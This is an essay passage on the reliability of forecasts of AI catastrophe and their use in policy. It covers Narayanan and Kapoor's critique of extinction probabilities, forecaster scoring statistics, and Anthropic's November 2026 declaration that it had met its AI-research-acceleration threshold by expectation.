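Neither the institute's summary nor the account by Parry and colleagues mentions a release decision that relied on these estimates. They would be hard to use that way because they apply to a world in which AI has certain abilities, while a developer needs to know how much risk one more model would add. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it relied on capability tests and a comparison with models already public.

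### Should anyone act on such numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, calculating it from a reliable theory, or using their own judgment. They argued that human extinction has no similar past events and that nobody has a reliable theory of AI to calculate from, as astronomers do for asteroids, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

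In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A government would struggle to use track records to decide whose estimates of small risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before the better one had a 95 percent chance of scoring higher under a standard scoring rule.

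That number is so large because the two answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, including roughly 1,000 about events with less than a 1 percent chance. That is far fewer, but still more than anyone could answer carefully.

The rule for clean test runs also applies to forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high. Testing an estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the same way takes about 30,000 possible disasters. Contests such as those on the forecasting website Metaculus in 2026 use questions that resolve within months, and mostly reward good judgment about events with a fair chance of happening. People or AI systems that win them may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of a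 rare catastrophe.

The survey about the laboratory trial supports this. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of a large outbreak still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. Selecting the best forecasters reduced the disagreement from a factor of 200 to about 70.

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government has to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. If officials leave open-weight releases alone, they are treating the danger as acceptable or the restrictions as useless. A stated probability lets other people ask for the reasons behind it and notice when it changes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an implicit estimate when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction.

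Their partial answer is that the burden of proof belongs on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Shrader-Frechette put it on those who benefit from a technology. More accurate forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should lose when the evidence is poor.

Numbers can mislead readers as badly as words do. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), by an analyst at Georgetown University, points out that officials can ask experts for things besides probabilities. For example, they could ask what evidence would change an expert's mind, which the 16 employees' answers did not reveal.

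Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against basing a law on a single median estimate, but their case is weaker against using a wide range of estimates along with the reasons for them. They limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. But a company that publishes a model's weights imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could reasonably ask the company for the same explanation they would expect from a government.

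### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold can be met if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's help, and the policy applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" this. The company presented its conclusion as a judgment, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed over the two weeks before the filing.

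In August, Anthropic had written more as if it were reporting a measurement. It stated in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of the private figures. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

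In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the published evidence and concluded that it had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Knowledgeable people therefore disagreed about whether a numerical threshold had been met.

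A company that counts expectations doesn't have to wait for benchmark scores, which may come too late to act on because they show how fast research was going when developers built the models. By November 2, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The announcement did not stop a release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." That is compatible with the announcement, which concerned the company's future research rather than a single model. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications." Its policy calls for measures such as recording critical development work and using AI to monitor employees and other AI systems for suspicious behavior.

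Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's forecast, even though it is honestly labeled as a judgment. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. By contrast, Geomatrix published its volcano experts' reasoning and ranges, so other geologists could see where they disagreed.
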